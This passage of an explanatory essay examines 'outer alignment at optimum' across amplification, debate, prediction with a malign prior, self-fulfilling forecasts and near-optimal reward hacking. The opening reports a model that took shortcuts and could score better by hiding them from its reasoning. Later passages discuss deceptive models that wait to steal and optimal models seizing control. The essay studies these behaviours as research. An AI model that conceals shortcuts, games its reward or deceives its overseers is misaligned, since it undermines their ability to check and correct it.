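The real model never reached this optimum, since it still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. But it could improve its score more easily by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them than by learning to solve hard problems honestly. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. If engineers could detect shortcuts in the program itself without reading the reasoning, penalising those shortcuts would make the honest policy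 the only optimal one on tasks with an honest solution.

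## What the definitions say about imitation, debate and prediction

Hubinger introduced outer alignment at optimum to compare ways of training AI on questions that people can't easily answer or check. Engineers have no list of correct answers to such questions, so they have to build the training signal from simpler judgements that people can make. Hubinger argued that the case for outer alignment was stronger for imitating people than for seeking their approval or winning debates in front of them. The main reason was that we know what a perfect imitator would do, but not what an optimal model would do in the other two cases.

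### A tree of people

In *imitative amplification*, a person answers questions with the help of a model, and engineers train the model to reproduce the person's answers. For example, to decide whether a town should build a bridge, the person asks the model what the bridge would cost and how many people would use it, and then writes an answer. The model learns to give that answer directly, so next time the person has a better assistant and can answer harder questions.

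Write Amp(M) for a person answering with the help of model M. A model with a perfect score satisfies

M = Amp(M)

It answers as a person would if they could consult a perfect imitation of a person who could consult another, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It amounts to a huge tree of people. If everyone asks two questions and there are ten levels below the top, the tree contains 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 people.

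The equation can have other solutions. If the person repeats whatever the model tells them, Amp(M) = M for every model, so even a harmful model is optimal. A limit on the number of levels prevents this, because people at the bottom must answer alone, which determines the answers one level up, and so on to the top. If people also always answer the same question in the same way, there is only one optimal set of answers, so requiring all optimal behaviour to be aligned is equivalent to requiring only some of it to be.

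This uniqueness depends on unlimited data. Hubinger notes in the overview of 11 proposals that training leads to HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor over all possible inputs.

Imitative amplification is therefore outer aligned if HCH is aligned. Hubinger thought there was a strong case that HCH is aligned, because it contains only people and the designers can choose their instructions. One commenter replied that human society also contains only people and often does things that no intelligent individual would choose. Another worry is that a misleading argument or a threat could corrupt one person, who would then pass it on to the others. Designers could guard against this by letting each person see only very short messages. But then the people might have to follow rules mechanically to solve hard problems, and they might together be running a dangerous program without any of them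 knowing.

Hubinger replied that he would instruct people not to run arbitrary programs. If that made the tree too weak to be useful, he argued, it would be uncompetitive, not unaligned. A commenter objected that on this view anyone could make HCH aligned by telling people to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger called this a good point and said his claim was that a tree of carefully instructed people was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

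None of the definitions rejects an objective for being useless, so the arithmetic tree passes them all. The overview deals with this by assessing competitiveness separately. But outer alignment and competitiveness are hard to separate here, because some problems may be too hard for the tree unless people search through many possible answers for the one they find most convincing. Such a search would give imitation the main weakness of training on approval.

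### Training on approval

In *approval-based amplification*, engineers train the model to give the answer that a person approves of most, and the person again uses the model for help. People can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have thought of, so the model might become more capable than HCH. The optimum is a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model maximises the approval of a person who consults the next model down, which maximises the approval of another person, and so on.

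Models may find answers that people approve of but shouldn't. Suppose the best honest report on the bridge gets 8 out of 10, while a report with a misleading traffic forecast gets 9. No honest model is optimal, so the objective fails even the some-optimum condition. If the person's assistant exposes the forecast and the misleading report gets 3 instead, an honest model may be optimal. Hubinger considered a good result very difficult to guarantee because it depends on many models at once, each of which has to satisfy a different subtree. This is a reason to doubt that the objective meets the all-optima condition, but it doesn't show that it fails.

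Designers could ask the person to write an answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes to it, which could make HCH the optimum again. Hubinger was sceptical because the person would still see the model's answer before rating it, and a persuasive one could change what they counted as close.

### Debate

In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which one wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model, Alice, defends a large change to some software while another, Bob, looks for bugs. Bob claims that a function returns the wrong value. Alice cites the documentation of a library that the function uses, and Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to check the version number.

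Alice will defend whichever answer is most likely to win, so debate is outer aligned only if honest, helpful answers win. In 2020, Hubinger called whether they do a very open question, because some false claims may be easier to defend than true ones.

A debater can defend a false claim by hiding the error where nobody can find it, which researchers call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. Alice then divides the range Bob picks into ten smaller ones. If only one range contains a factor each time, Bob has one chance in 100,000 of guessing correctly in all five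 rounds.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true, without having to find the error. Alice then has to pick a subclaim whose probability Bob got wrong and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If Bob gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor, Alice can't gain much, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

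The protocol works only for arguments that are *stable*. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 papers support it, 17 of them would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, but if only 50 do, a single wrong paper is enough. An argument is ρ-stable if

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong. Here ρ is 66/17, or about 4, in the first case and 50 in the second. Alice may lose when defending a true claim if every available argument for it is unstable.

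### Does the guarantee cover every optimal strategy?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. This is the "all" quantifier, applied to pairs of strategies. Their equilibria are of the *Stackelberg* kind, where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses the best reply. They prove that in every such equilibrium

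chance that Alice's answer is correct > 1 − 5ε

The proof requires that Alice can answer the subquestions, and that the arguments are stable, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, where d is the number of rounds. To guarantee 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 5, each requirement may fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million. Bob also needs much more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 8^q when Alice splits each claim into q subclaims. This term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The current version of the proof, from July 2026, corrects an error in the original definition of stability.

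The guarantee is an average over questions, so Alice could be wrong every time about some rare subject. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove this weakness with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice lists 66 supporting papers for a false claim. At least 17 of them must be bad, so Bob has at least about a 26% chance of picking a bad one at random. If Alice relies on only 50 papers, Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

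When papers rest on other papers, Bob has to pick correctly at every level. With five levels like this one, his chance of doing so is about 0.1%, and it would take about 4,000 debates to have a 99% chance of catching Alice at least once. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better.

In this protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the opponent does. But another strategy can still tie with it. Suppose Bob stops choosing at random and always picks the first paper on the list:

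| | Bob picks at random | Bob always picks the first paper |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| Alice lies, but not about the first paper | Alice almost always loses | Alice wins |

The bottom right cell isn't an equilibrium, because Bob would do better by picking at random. In every equilibrium, Alice is honest. But Bob loses to an honest Alice either way, so training may give Bob no reason to keep picking at random. If Bob stops, Alice does equally well by lying or being honest. Engineers who rely on the guarantee therefore have to keep Bob picking at random, for instance by sometimes training Bob against dishonest opponents.

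*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, Alice can still choose among winning arguments that differ in what else they convey to the judge. The guarantees therefore cover every equilibrium if "aligned" means giving correct answers, but not if it also depends on the other effects of Alice's arguments.

Training may also fail to find a winning strategy that exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn from experience how the judge decides. In some cases, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This is a problem with the training process, so it doesn't count against the objective under Hubinger's definitions.

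Errors by the judge are different because they change what the debaters are rewarded for. Lechner and colleagues construct problems where a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. With d = 20 and 100 wrong verdicts, the learner could make something like 2,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner is meant to see the right label after each attempt, 100 wrong labels need not cause many more than 100 mistakes.

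An AI judge would be cheaper than a person but may not give the same results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after a debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what the judges already believed. Debate helped people correct themselves but did not help weaker AI models.

### A prior full of schemers

Prediction looks safer than persuasion because the right answers come from the world. A predictor still needs a *prior*, a weight for each possible explanation before it sees any data, because data alone never determine what comes next. The *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, includes every computer program that might be producing the data and gives shorter programs more weight, roughly 2⁻ⁿ for a program of n bits. The predictor discards programs that contradict the data so far and takes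 a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu explains why this could be dangerous. Some short programs simulate whole universes, some of which may contain intelligent beings. If those beings worked out that someone was using the universal prior to make decisions, they could output correct data for a long time and then change one important prediction to suit themselves. Suppose the shortest program that outputs only correct data is 110 bits long and the beings' program is 100 bits. Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference matters. The beings' program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so it almost entirely determines the prediction.

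*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation where this would matter. People want the conclusions of someone who is about to spend a year thinking in a sealed room. To avoid the wait, they use a predictor to forecast what this person will write. If the simulated beings control the prediction, they can supply their own advice instead.

Hubinger counted this argument against the outer alignment of *microscope AI*, a proposal to train a predictive model and then study its internals for knowledge people can use. Hubinger reasoned that perfect prediction would require something like Bayesian inference on the universal prior, so if that prior is malign, the optimum is too. Hubinger added that the argument relies on a limit no computer can reach, and that practical approximations might be completely fine.

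### Finnveden's reply

Lukas Finnveden disagreed in *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*. He argued that imitating someone means predicting what they will do and then doing it. If reliance on prediction makes microscope AI outer misaligned, it must make imitative amplification outer misaligned too, but Hubinger's overview treated the two differently.

Finnveden thought that imitative amplification and some versions of microscope AI were outer aligned at the optimum. Hubinger's later definition counts every data point the model encounters. Under that definition the beings' program isn't optimal, because it gets a worse loss on the prediction it changes. A model that answers every science question correctly can't work against people, because changing any answer would make that answer wrong. The malign prior is therefore a problem of inner alignment. Hubinger had argued the same about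 deceptive models such as the waiting assistant, which pays invoices correctly until it can steal.

This is convincing as long as each question has only one right answer. If graders accept any working design for a bridge, a model can choose among many designs without losing points, and some of them may have harmful effects that the graders don't check for.

The results under the three conditions are the same as for the waiting assistant, because the honest program and the beings' program fit the data seen so far equally well. The universal prior favours the shorter program, so the objective fails again if we judge it by the model that this method of learning selects.

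Shah agreed that the problem was one of inner alignment and offered a simpler argument. The definition concerns the optimum, but inference on the universal prior is a learning process. With infinite data, this process stops being malign in the usual sense. The danger is that the beings might take control after a finite amount of data.

But Shah doubted that this solved the problem for *STEM AI*, a proposal to train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics. If the objective is to do the best possible science, the optimal model might take over the world to get more laboratories. Finnveden replied that this depends on the set-up, and that image classifiers, for example, would have no such incentive. Shah then asked whether a classifier would still be outer aligned if the labels for dogs and cats were swapped in its training data, or if humans were labelled as gorillas. If the answer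 is yes, we learn very little about an objective by calling it outer aligned. If it is no, then classifiers trained on ordinary labels aren't outer aligned either, because someone could always improve the categories. Finnveden said the bad classifier was aligned but less useful, but had some sympathy for the view that "aligned" doesn't apply to it at all.

Finnveden's next example was a language model that could output a text so disturbing that its researchers would hand over control of the world. If the objective is to minimize total loss over all time, the optimal model might output this text and then feed itself easy questions. For instance, a wrong answer might add 1 point of loss but lead to ten easy questions that each reduce the loss by 0.5 points, for a net reduction of 4. If the objective is to predict each word correctly when asked, the wrong answer is never optimal. Finnveden expected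 supervised learning to select for the second kind of behaviour. Shah tentatively agreed for the simplest training methods, but thought the opposite could happen if engineers also tuned the training settings based on the results.

Another commenter disliked having the definition assume that the AI isn't in a simulation, since that might be false. Finnveden answered that with infinite data the AI would eventually see any simulators intervene, so it wouldn't have to assume anything. The commenter accepted classing the malign prior as an inner alignment problem but noted that it could also be an outer one.

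One commenter thought the question was badly posed because prediction isn't a well-defined optimisation problem until someone specifies a prior. With the universal prior, the objective may be malign. If the objective is instead the average loss on what actually happens, it looks outer aligned, but the designers still have to predict the future correctly, and that now includes the whole inner alignment problem. In a discussion of *formal inner alignment prospectus*, a commenter similarly argues that the objective, the data and the prior have to be treated as a unit, because changing one can be equivalent to changing another.

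Finnveden tried to define the missing data for language models without using a universal prior. He considered all the ways that random quantum events could have made history unfold since some past moment, such as the creation of the internet, and kept only the histories in which researchers trained the same model on the same text. Most of these histories also contain text that the researchers didn't use, and the optimal model is the one that predicts this text best on average. Finnveden thought this was mostly well defined but worried that it was contrived. Nobody could compute it, so it helps only with deciding what "optimal" means.

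### Forecasts that make themselves true

Finnveden recognised that prediction itself may be outer misaligned in one case, when a forecast affects the outcome. Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, savers leave their money in, and the bank has a 1% chance of failing. If the figure is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 99%.

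A forecast of 1% is then correct, and so is a forecast of 99%. Both have an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.056, and every other forecast has a higher loss. The earlier result that a strictly proper scoring rule has only one best forecast doesn't apply, because it assumes the forecast doesn't change the probability.

If we count only the forecast that keeps savers calm as aligned, small changes to the example give three different results:

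| Chance of failure if savers stay calm | Chance of failure if they panic | Loss of the calm forecast | Loss of the panic forecast | All-optima condition | Some-optimum condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.056 | 0.056 | Fails | Passes |
| 5% | 99% | 0.199 | 0.056 | Fails | Fails |
| 1% | 90% | 0.056 | 0.325 | Passes | Passes |

In the second row, only the panic forecast is optimal, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. Finnveden made the same point about the whole world, which would be very predictable if everyone were dead.

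The first row is the one where "all" and "some" give different results. More data won't break the tie, because both forecasts are as accurate as possible every month. If there are ten such banks, and each responds only to its own forecast, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 optimal sets of forecasts. An AI with its own aims could decide which banks fail without making a worse forecast than an aligned AI. Finnveden's argument ruled out this room for malice for questions with a single right answer. The objective meets the some-optimum condition because one of the 1,024 sets keeps every bank open.

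The verdict is less clear on the intent reading. An AI that publishes 99% is truthful and may not intend to harm the bank. But an AI that understands the effect of its forecasts and is trying to do what people want would publish 1%, which is equally true.

The commenter who asked for a prior pointed out that these incentives are part of the optimum whenever we judge a predictor by its performance in deployment, even if its training ends before anyone uses it. Judging by deployment data therefore addresses the malign prior but introduces self-fulfilling forecasts.

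Designers could avoid the incentive by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads until the month is over. If savers stay calm when they see no forecast, the best forecast in the first row is 1%, and the tie disappears. But a forecast chosen this way doesn't account for its own effects. If even a published risk of 1% makes savers withdraw their money, the forecast will be accurate only when nobody reads it.

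## Models that come close to the optimum without reaching it

Real training stops before it reaches the optimum. Hubinger still judged a loss by its optimal models because of Goodhart's law, which can operate in four ways.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure and a goal can diverge under optimisation. In the *regressional* kind, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. If exam marks depend equally on ability and luck, students who score 20 marks above average are only about 10 marks above average in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the *extremal* kind, the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. For example, a wind gauge may read too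 low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict storm damage as they usually do.

The *causal* kind occurs when someone's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. The *adversarial* kind occurs when someone with different goals exploits the measure. In a famous story that may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

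Hubinger thought an aligned optimum almost entirely rules out the extremal and causal kinds of Goodhart failure, because low loss and alignment still go together at the extreme. The regressional and adversarial kinds can't occur at the optimum itself but can occur on the way there. A model might pursue something that merely correlates with the objective (regressional), or it might be deceptive (adversarial).

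A good optimum gives less protection than it seems to against extremal Goodhart, where a measure stops tracking the goal at high scores, because the models just below the optimum can still be bad. Suppose an exam has 100 questions, and 99 of them can be answered by cramming. Students who understand most of the subject get 90, students who only cram get 99, and only students who understand everything get 100. A perfect score then guarantees understanding, but a school that raises its marks from 90 to 99 may have replaced understanding with cramming.

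### Widening the margin

To study those models, choose a margin ε and write L\* for the lowest possible loss, or for the limit that the loss approaches if no model reaches it. The *near-optimal set* is

Near(L, ε) = {M ∈ 𝓜 : L(M) ≤ L\* + ε}

With a margin of zero, the set contains only the optimal models. Widening the margin can add models but can't remove any, so the condition that all models in the set are aligned becomes harder to meet, and the condition that some are aligned becomes easier. davidad's proposal uses the "all" condition, requiring every policy that scores close enough to the maximum to be desirable.

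Even a small margin makes the version with "some" too easy to satisfy. In the earlier example, graders preferred a persuasive falsehood on 10 of 1,000 questions, so no honest policy is optimal. With a margin of 10 points, an honest policy is near-optimal and the objective passes, although the grading is as bad as before.

One clear advantage of the version with "all" over its exact counterpart is that the near-optimal set can't be empty if the margin is above zero. The one-weight classifier with loss log(1 + e^(−w)) has no optimal model, but with a margin of 0.1 its near-optimal models are those with w of at least 2.25. All of them favour the correct label, so the objective rightly passes. It also rightly fails if someone swaps the labels, because all the near-optimal models then favour the wrong one.

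### One harmful answer in a million

Now suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, each with one good answer and one harmful one. A good answer has a loss of 0 and a harmful answer has a loss of 1. The model class contains all functions. The only optimal model always gives the good answer, so the objective meets every condition at the optimum. But a model that gives the harmful answer on just one input has an average loss of only 0.000001.

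| Margin | Most harmful answers a near-optimal model can give | All near-optimal models aligned? | Some near-optimal model aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.0000005 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.000001 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | No | Yes |

With a margin of one millionth, the near-optimal set contains 1,000,001 models, only one of which is aligned. Few engineers could train a model to within a millionth of the optimum, or tell if they had. They would need about three million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once. So this objective counts as outer aligned if the definition considers only the optimum, but not if it includes every model within any practical margin.

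Engineers could raise the penalty. A harmful answer that costs c points on an input of probability p adds p × c to the average loss, so the condition excludes it only if

p × c > ε

With a margin of 0.01 and an input that occurs with a probability of one in a million, the penalty must be more than 10,000 points. A penalty that large fixes the objective in theory, but the input still has to appear in training. About 90% of runs with 100,000 random examples would not include it.

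Christiano described a more extreme case in a conversation on AXRP (2021). A system might work well on its training distribution except that one in every quadrillion of its decisions is to start killing everyone. Training gives only an average-case guarantee, which is not enough when a single decision by a deployed system could do enormous harm. Christiano would group such failures with those caused by a change of distribution, because both involve situations improbable in training.

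### Disagreements just below the optimum

Two rewards can agree on the best policy and still disagree about policies that are nearly as good. Suppose a delivery robot can take the coast road, the inland road or a short cut through a garden. These are truly worth 10, 6 and 0, and a stand-in reward gives them 10, 5 and 2. The two rewards rank the three routes identically, but they disagree about robots that sometimes choose at random:

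| Robot's habit | Stand-in reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the coast road | 10 | 10 |
| Inland road 10% of the time, otherwise coast | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Garden 5% of the time, otherwise coast | 9.6 | 9.5 |

If training moves the robot from the second habit to the third, the stand-in reward rises and the true reward falls. Making both detours rarer brings the two habits closer to the optimum, but the third habit still earns more stand-in reward and less true reward than the second.

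Skalse and colleagues prove that their result about hackable rewards still holds if we consider only policies within a set margin of the optimum, for any margin above zero. The only exceptions are again pairs of rewards that rank all these policies in the same order and pairs in which one reward gives them all the same score. So considering only good policies doesn't make a stand-in reward unhackable.

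But this means only that the two rewards rank some pair of near-optimal policies in opposite orders. Training may not move from one policy to the other, and the difference may not matter. With these three routes, the robot's shortfall in true reward is never more than 1.25 times its shortfall in stand-in reward, so a robot within 0.1 of the best stand-in score is within 0.125 of the best true one. The danger comes from objectives where this ratio is huge. If one of the harmful answers in the previous example lowers the true reward by a million points but adds only one point to the training loss, the ratio is a million.

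*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same result for a robot that has the right reward but an inaccurate model of its surroundings. For any margin above zero, some two near-optimal policies rank in opposite orders in the robot's model and in reality, with the same two exceptions. Limiting the robot to a finite list of policies helps less here than it does with rewards. For any reward and almost any finite list, there is a different, non-constant reward that never reverses the order of two policies on the list. No such general guarantee exists for models of the environment.

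The paper also gives a positive result for larger disagreements. Say that two environments *seriously* disagree about a pair of policies if each favours a different one by more than ε. Suppose the reward for each step is between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the two environments' predictions of the next state. Then no set of policies contains a serious disagreement as long as the planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

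H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For ε = 1 and δ = 1%, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate raises H only to 101. Even within this horizon, the definition of serious disagreement doesn't rule out a policy that looks very slightly better in the model but is more than one point worse in reality.

A guarantee can also cover only the exact optimum. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that a policy optimal for a repaired reward is no worse than a given reference policy under the true reward. It follows that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable on the set containing only these two policies. A policy slightly short of the optimum isn't in that set, so the theorem doesn't rule out its being worse than the reference policy.

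### Stopping before the reward goes wrong

An objective with a bad optimum can also be useful when a model falls short of that optimum. Suppose a robot has three hours to work on a house. Cleaning a room takes two hours, spraying a room with air freshener takes one, and the robot can do part of a room. The stand-in reward gives one point for each room cleaned and one for each room sprayed, but only cleaning has real value.

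If training raises the stand-in reward by the steepest route, cleaning and spraying increase together until they fill the robot's available time, with one room cleaned and one sprayed. The stand-in score is then 2 and the true value is 1. After that, the robot can raise its score only by cleaning less and spraying more. At the optimum it sprays three rooms and cleans none, for a stand-in score of 3 and a true value of 0.

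*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward often rises and then falls during training on a stand-in reward. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in the same space. If the angle between the stand-in and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, both increase at first. When training reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

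To see how common this is, they generated small environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew pairs of random rewards, blended each pair in different proportions to make stand-ins at various distances from the true reward, and optimised the stand-ins with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, this figure is weak evidence of how often the same would happen with rewards that people design.

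The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the stand-in and true rewards is at most θ. They should stop before the first step for which

gain in stand-in reward ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the stand-in reward

In the cleaning example, we can plot rooms cleaned against rooms sprayed. The stand-in reward is the direction (1, 1), with length 1.41, and the true reward is (1, 0), so the angle between them is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The stand-in reward rises by 1.41 per unit of distance until the robot runs out of time. After that it rises by 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training with one room cleaned and one sprayed.

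Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step can't lower any true reward within the angle θ if it meets the threshold, but lowers at least one if it falls below. If the gain per unit of distance shrinks throughout training, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy along that route.

In the experiments, the rule prevented the fall every time, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment. The cleaning robot also does less well than it could have, since it could have cleaned one and a half rooms by spending all three hours on cleaning. The rule also requires the designers to know the angle. If they wrongly believe it is at most 15 degrees, the threshold drops to 0.37, and training continues until the robot only sprays.

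Limited optimisation is safe here because of the route that training takes, which the near-optimal set doesn't capture. A robot that sprays two rooms and cleans none also has a stand-in score of 2, so any margin wide enough to include the good stopping point also includes a useless policy.

### Turner's objection

If the route training takes matters this much, studying the loss's optimum may be a mistake. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner objects to judging losses by their optimum and compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. In his account, each training step changes the network slightly, and these changes build up habits of thought. The scores the loss would give in extreme situations that never come up in training have no effect on the network. Richard Ngo had similarly argued that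 an objective matters because samples drawn from it shape an agent's motivations, so people should worry less about its extreme optima.

One of Turner's examples is a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve chronic pain. It also gave her intense pleasure, and she spent whole days pressing the button that activated it while neglecting her family and her hygiene. This is roughly what happens when someone optimises the human reward system effectively, yet in ordinary life the same system produces people who love their families. The example supports Turner's claim that a reward with a terrible optimum can train good values. It also shows why the optimum can matter, because the woman's life went wrong once she could reach it.

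In Turner's essay, an imaginary defender of outer alignment argues that even if every objective can be gamed, some are harder to game than others. Turner replies that these differences in safety stop mattering in the limit, because strong enough optimisation will defeat any imperfect objective. That is a fair reply to someone who cares only about the limit, but not to someone who plans to stop optimising early, as the cleaning robot's designers did.

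The defender also points out that engineers control reward functions much better than they control what a model comes to value, and that there is a large body of theory about optimal policies. Turner accepts the first point but would stop using that theory, including one of Turner's own theorems, as a guide to alignment, because being able to reason precisely about optimal reward doesn't make it the right thing to reason about.

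Turner agrees with the defender that rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour has worked well in practice, but thinks it works because of the habits it reinforces. Its success doesn't imply that the reward must have no bad maxima far outside normal experience. Turner also concedes that for chess it is fine to reward winning and let training work out the rest, since a computer can check exactly who has won.

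Turner argues that if the objective became more capable along with the agent, it would have to correctly grade every plan the agent could consider at every stage. Turner is 95% confident that objectives for real-world tasks will always have inputs that get high scores for the wrong reasons, and argues that it would be better to train an agent that is not motivated to look for such inputs.

The experiments in which changing the prompt altered what a model learned from the same answers support Turner's view of training. But engineers also use objectives to choose among a finished model's outputs, and then the scores directly determine which output is kept. Suppose one answer in 500 is a persuasive falsehood that scores higher than any honest answer. If the model gives a single answer, the chance of a falsehood is 0.2%. If engineers generate 1,000 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, the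 chance is about 86%, even if the model has no goal of deceiving anyone. Turner's objection is therefore much stronger for objectives used only in training.

### One step of one strategy

Turner's essay opens by criticising a plan that Christiano outlined in the AXRP conversation. The first step is to develop an objective that captures what people want "well enough to be getting on with". The second is to build a system that has internalised that objective and isn't optimising for anything else. Christiano uses "outer alignment" mainly for the first step of such a plan. Other strategies may not have this step, and Christiano doesn't think you can generally look at a finished system and say which part is outer alignment and which is inner.

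In his own research, Christiano finds it more useful to distinguish between low and high stakes. Stakes are low when no single decision can do much damage. Engineers can then keep retraining a system while people use it, so a good reward is enough. For example, a program that sorts a company's post may misdirect a new kind of form for a few days, until engineers retrain it on its mistakes. It never has to be optimal, and one error in a million letters hardly matters. The same error rate could be disastrous in a program that controls a dam, because the engineers may not get a chance to retrain it.

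Christiano prefers this distinction because it describes the situation in which people use the system. It is riskier to assume that a model will internalise whatever objective it is trained on, because researchers may end up relying on that assumption for most of their solution. Working on the low-stakes case first avoids this risk, but leaves rare catastrophic failures as a separate problem. Christiano expected that the techniques that eventually solve both problems wouldn't divide neatly into outer and inner alignment techniques.
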